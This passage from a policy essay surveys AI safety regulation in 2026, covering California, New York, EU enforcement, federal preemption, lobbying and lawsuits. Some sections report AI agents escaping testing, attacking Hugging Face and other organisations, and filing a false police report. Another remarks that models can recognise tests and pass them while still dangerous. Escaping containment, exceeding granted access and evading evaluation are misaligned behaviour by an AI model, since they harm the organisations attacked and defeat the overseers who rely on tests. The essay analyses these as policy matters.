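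In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without a safeguard that the company's framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require it in that case. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty. Such disputes are likely while frameworks remain as vague as Stelling and colleagues found them.

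SB 53's incident-reporting rules also do not cover every theft of model weights. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, but weight theft counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it secret, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical incident. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would close this gap by treating weight theft as a critical incident in its own right.

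New York's shorter deadline will give officials earlier warning. The RAISE Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. A permanent staff could compare companies and notice when one discloses much less than the rest. The act takes effect in January 2027, so New York has not yet been able to enforce it.

### What the European Commission can do

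Europe's law gives officials much more power. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle other AI systems. The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

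According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can take three increasingly forceful steps:

1. It can demand documents, such as a developer's technical records and reports on its models.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may ask for access to the source code.
3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk, or in an extreme case to withdraw the model from the European market.

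The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing to provide information is itself punishable, so a developer cannot safely hide a problem by ignoring the first request. Article 101 of the Act also applies the full maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, to such refusals, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million.

Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and ask other developers more questions.

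The AI Office's main weakness is its small size. The threat of a 3% fine does little to deter breaches if staff don't have time to read the documents that would reveal them. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and the supply of outside experts who could evaluate those models as even smaller. A report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

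The incidents of summer 2026 will probably be the first serious test. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked for more details, including whether any victims were in the EU. The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission says that so far it has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

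The Act's exemption for research may decide the outcome. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the attacks could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reported in October that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If it does not, Europe's largest penalties will not apply to some of the harm that developers have least commercial reason to prevent. Developers will have to take as much care before an internal test as before a release if the Commission wins.

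Fines may take time even in a strong case. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says companies took the law more seriously once they saw officials enforcing it. The Commission can also close an AI case by making a developer's promises legally binding. That could bring faster improvements than a long lawsuit if the promises are specific enough to check.

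### The case against mandates

Critics of mandates argue that companies learn to satisfy inspectors instead of making their products safe. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a formality and assume that it makes them secure. The danger is greater with AI because models can recognise tests, so a developer might pass every required test and still release a dangerous model. Flexible rules reduce this problem only if inspectors understand the technology well enough to reject a bad plan.

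Rules can also become outdated. The chemical guidance fell more than ten years behind, and some plants no longer found it relevant, even though their industry changes far more slowly than AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law can reduce the risk of entrenching bad measures by stating a general duty and leaving the technical details to a regulator that can update them. An expiry date can also force a review, but it may end useful rules too. The chemical programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023, and since then officials have been unable to enforce even the parts that were still useful.

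Thresholds based on computing power are especially likely to become outdated. As training methods improve, a developer will be able to build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, and the law won't cover it unless somebody lowers the threshold. The law will then apply to more companies, many of them small.

Small companies have reason to worry about compliance, since much of its cost is the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million-a-year programme takes about 0.02% of the revenue of a developer earning $30 billion, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. Some small firms have given up defence work because of its security rules, and small health providers have struggled to complete the required risk assessments. California limits the burden by reserving most duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, but this could leave out a start-up that uses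 investors' money to train a very capable model long before it earns that much.

Large companies may welcome rules that keep small rivals out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a problem known as regulatory capture. AI regulators are vulnerable to it because they need experts whom developers also want to hire, and because developers know the most about testing their own models. Private negotiations over binding promises would give a company another chance to protect itself. Laufer and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation for companies that ask for rules, but outsiders cannot tell from the request alone which explanation is right. A rule that requires more than the largest developers already do is less likely to be a product of capture than one that imposes their current practices on everyone else.

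Finally, strict rules may slow domestic developers while foreign ones continue without them. Mitch and colleagues take this concern seriously, particularly about China. Europe partly avoids this problem by applying the same duties to every company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based. But a foreign developer can stay out of the European market and still build a model that threatens Europeans, and a company that faces a costly rule may release its products elsewhere first.

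The size of this disadvantage depends on the duty. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident takes a few people's time and hardly delays a model. Long compulsory tests before every release could delay a developer by months, which matters a great deal if its lead is only that long.

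## How far each measure depends on political will

A mandate protects people only after a legislature passes it and someone enforces it. Most measures that would bind careless developers need the agreement of several people, any of whom can refuse, while the measures that need little agreement mostly bind developers who are already willing. The table compares these measures, mainly as they stand in the United States.

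| Measure | Who must act | Who can block it | How easily someone can reverse it | What remains if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company commitments** | The company's managers and board | Any company that declines to sign | At any time, by rewriting the promise | Testing that customers pay for |
| **Outside assessors** | A developer and an assessor | The developer | When the agreement ends | The developer's own tests, and outsiders' tests of released models |
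| **Liability through existing courts** | A victim or attorney general, then a judge | A judge who dismisses the case | Slowly, by appeal or a new law | Damage to reputation, and fear of a later suit |
| **New liability law** | A legislature, and a governor or president | Committee chairs, or a veto | By repeal | Existing law on negligence and faulty products |
| **Compulsory insurance** | A legislature, then insurers willing to sell cover | The same people, and insurers who refuse | By repeal, or by lowering the required cover | Voluntary policies, many of which exclude AI |
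| **Purchasing rules** | An agency or the White House, sometimes Congress | Senior officials, or suppliers who stay away | Quickly, often without a vote | Terms that each agency negotiates |
| **Grants** | A legislature that votes the money and an agency that spends it | Budget negotiators | At the next budget | Donors' money and companies' own research |
| **Disclosure laws** | A state or national legislature, then an enforcer | A governor's veto, or Congress overriding the states | By repeal or federal override | Whatever companies choose to publish |
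| **Enforced security standards** | A legislature, and a regulator with enough staff | The same people, and officials who withhold funds | By repeal, expiry or staff cuts | The protection developers buy for themselves |

Lawsuits under existing law are the main exception to the pattern. A victim can sue without persuading a legislature, and the developer cannot decline to take part.

An official can usually stop a measure that another official could start alone. The White House budget office withdrew its software security requirement in January 2026 without a vote in Congress, and the Pentagon suspended its certification rule in July. Ji and Lohn write in CyberScoop that the federal government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and then revoked them. It also cut the resources of CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian computer systems. A statute is harder to pass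 and, for the same reasons, harder to repeal.

### California's veto and the law that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities in August 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose breach caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

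OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but California's legislators have not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

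Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53. The new law kept the written safety plan but dropped the yearly audit and the shutdown requirement. It also capped fines at $1 million, whereas the vetoed bill would have allowed a first penalty of up to $20 million for a model that cost $200 million in computing to train.

In 2025, New York legislators passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if those maximums were cut to $1 million and $3 million.

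Both states ended up with a law, and supporters of compromise can fairly say that a second veto would have left them without one. But the governors removed or shrank the parts that burdened developers most. Companies already had some commercial reason to publish safety plans, but much less reason to let an outsider check them.

### One objection in the Senate

On 29 September 2026, while Trump was meeting AI executives at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill with mandatory safety reviews. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would report incidents within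 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote. The request fails if any senator objects (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate then left Washington, and Warner expected it to return only after the 3 November elections.

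A single senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so Cruz's objection does not show that a majority opposed the bill. Senate leaders could have scheduled an ordinary vote, though most bills then need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The bill did not yet have a number when Warner made the request, and few senators could have studied it closely. Cruz's argument that Congress should not legislate hastily was therefore reasonable, whatever his other motives.

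Cruz also argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said that a federal standard must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. He was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that the talks were at a standstill, with no committee action likely before the election.

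Some Republicans have supported AI rules. Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Earlier in September, John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, but that request also failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senators of both parties want some kind of law, but that is of little use while they disagree about who should hold the power and what should happen to state laws.

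### Washington against the states

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so the states have written most of the American rules. Companies complain that they could face fifty sets of deadlines and definitions, and the complaint has some force. Congress can override state laws (preemption) and set one national standard. That standard could be simpler and stronger, but it could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

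In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again by November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Since then the main attempts have come from the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them:

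- In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

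None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Colorado, however, gave way before any court ruled. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with unfair treatment in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC says the new version lost many important safety and testing requirements. Businesses were already pressing Colorado to weaken the law before the suits, so the suits may not have been decisive, but they made the law more expensive to defend.

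In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have looked for a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first draft, published in June. A safety group criticised that draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. California and New York regulate developers mainly through risk transparency and incident reporting, and SB 1047 would have added outside auditing.

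In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal law would override only state laws that protected people less. Deciding which law is more protective could be hard, because a state might require faster incident reports than Congress but accept less detail. Companies would still face different rules in different states, so they would lose much of what they want from a federal law.

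*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. This could be a good trade for supporters of mandates if the government had the staff and money to use its new power. Otherwise, they would lose working state laws in exchange for a federal power that went unused.

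### Delays and expiry

A mandate may still need political support after it becomes law. The EU's AI Act set detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Many of these requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, which was a practical reason to wait, but European leaders also worried that the rules would hold back their own industry.

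The amendment delayed the high-risk rules but not the duties on developers of general-purpose models. A business that had paid to comply with the high-risk rules on time therefore gained little over one that had waited. Companies may now reasonably doubt the next deadline, and they do less work in advance when they expect a delay.

The American chemical security programme ended because its law had an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Senator Rand Paul objected to a request to pass the extension by unanimous consent, the Senate left for its summer break, and the government's authority over about 3,200 high-risk sites lapsed on 28 July.

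Paul and Cruz used the same procedure, and each time the law's default took effect. No AI safety board was created, and a chemical plant programme that almost the whole House supported came to an end. An AI law with an expiry date would need fresh political will at each renewal, perhaps years after the incident that led to it. A law that required regular review but stayed in force unless Congress repealed it would avoid this.

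### Why worried voters get few laws

The costs of a safety rule fall on a few companies, while its benefits are spread over everybody. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would cost five developers $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion, at a cost to the developers of $1 billion. Each developer has reason to spend millions fighting the rule, but nobody would hire a lobbyist to gain $10. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965. It makes the people who might gain from prevention hard to organise, especially since they don't know who they are until the harm occurs.

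OpenAI reported $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Much more money now goes to campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. The group favours one national framework over state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. If two months of compulsory testing would cost one developer $100 million, as in the earlier example, preventing a single such delay would save almost as much as the group said it raised.

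The industry is divided, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the companies' increasingly urgent warnings with a lack of urgency in Washington. A chief executive may sincerely want a rule that binds every rival and still oppose the particular bill before Congress. Political spending also doesn't always decide the outcome, as the 99 to 1 vote showed.

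Rivalry with China weakens support for rules that delay model releases, because a politician who votes for a delay could be blamed if China moves ahead. But it can strengthen support for security work. In December 2025, when Congress could not agree on general safety duties, it told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys. Mandates to protect model weights from foreign spies may therefore be easier to pass than mandates to test models before release.

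Polls show that the public is worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most adults said AI was developing too fast.

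People give up nothing by answering a survey question about AI safety, so their answers are weak evidence of how they will vote. Smith (2026) observes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that years of public dislike of social media brought little regulation. That comparison may be too pessimistic for AI harms that investigators can trace to a particular company's agent, such as a break-in.

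Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so Republicans will no longer be able to block bills as committee chairs. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, found industry leaders already bracing for this in early October, despite their warm welcome at the White House. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote and connects the fall to the new Congress. A Democratic bill will still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves but has also said he is open to more guardrails.

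### Whether accidents create will

Accidents have sometimes broken this kind of deadlock. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Nobody had tested the mixture for safety because no law required it. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

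A bill to reform the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938, about eight months after the poisonings. Officials had already spent years preparing the bill, and both the cause of the deaths and the remedy were obvious. Without a bill close to passing, public anger might have faded before Congress acted.

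The AI incidents of 2026 were frightening but much less deadly. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also alleges that the number of suspected incidents under investigation rose from dozens to thousands. The plaintiff cites news reports for these allegations.

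The incidents led to action, mostly by companies and officials that did not need a new law. OpenAI shelved a model, companies signed the voluntary accord, and European officials asked for documents. The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating AI companies, and in October it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for records about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed safeguards, but Congress left without passing any.

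It is too early to say that the incidents failed to produce a law. Less than five months have passed since the July attack, while the drug act took eight months with a bill already under way and more than 100 people dead. Senator Brian Schatz said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue afterwards. A legislature that works this way may regulate quickly after a disaster, which would help with harms that do limited damage the first time but would not protect the first victims.

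Accidents can also lead to the wrong rule. Legislators in a hurry tend to prohibit what has just gone wrong, such as agents escaping from a test, and may overlook a model theft that nobody has noticed. Drafting bills before an accident therefore has some value, even if they have no chance of passing at the time. Congress could take up Warner's bill again, for example.

### Asking judges to stop development

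Some campaigners have asked the courts to impose limits on AI that Congress has not passed. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

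The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs say it is unlawful to let AI systems improve themselves repeatedly or to try to build AGI or superintelligence. They say the same of deploying systems that could cause a catastrophe, break into other people's computers or get out of their developers' control.

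They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Their evidence includes the executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

The plaintiffs first have to show that they have the right to sue. California requires a private plaintiff under this law to have lost money or property, and a future catastrophe cannot have caused such a loss yet. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Their argument is strengthened by a 2023 case in which California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

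Winning the order would be harder. A judge could plausibly restrain a company whose agents keep hacking, because hacking is already illegal, but no statute forbids building a more capable model. The judge would also have to define "more capable", check that the companies obeyed, and weigh the harm to everyone who uses their products. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical of suits meant to prevent an AI disaster. An order would also bind only these companies, so a foreign developer or a new American one could still build more capable models.

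The case could also discourage candour. If a chief executive's public estimate of the danger becomes evidence for shutting the company down, its lawyers will advise saying less, and the public will lose one of its few sources of information about what developers fear. Developers already face the opposite claim in the September antitrust suit over their leaders' support for slowing down.

In September Florida made a narrower request, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, in a suit it had filed in June. This request has a better chance because a judge could appoint a monitor more easily than define and police a ban on progress. The motion was still pending in mid-November, but Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until more safeguards were in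 place. The filing may have had little to do with the pause, since the company was also dealing with the break-ins, a shelved model and federal investigators at the time. No court ordered the pause, so OpenAI can decide for itself when the safeguards are good enough.
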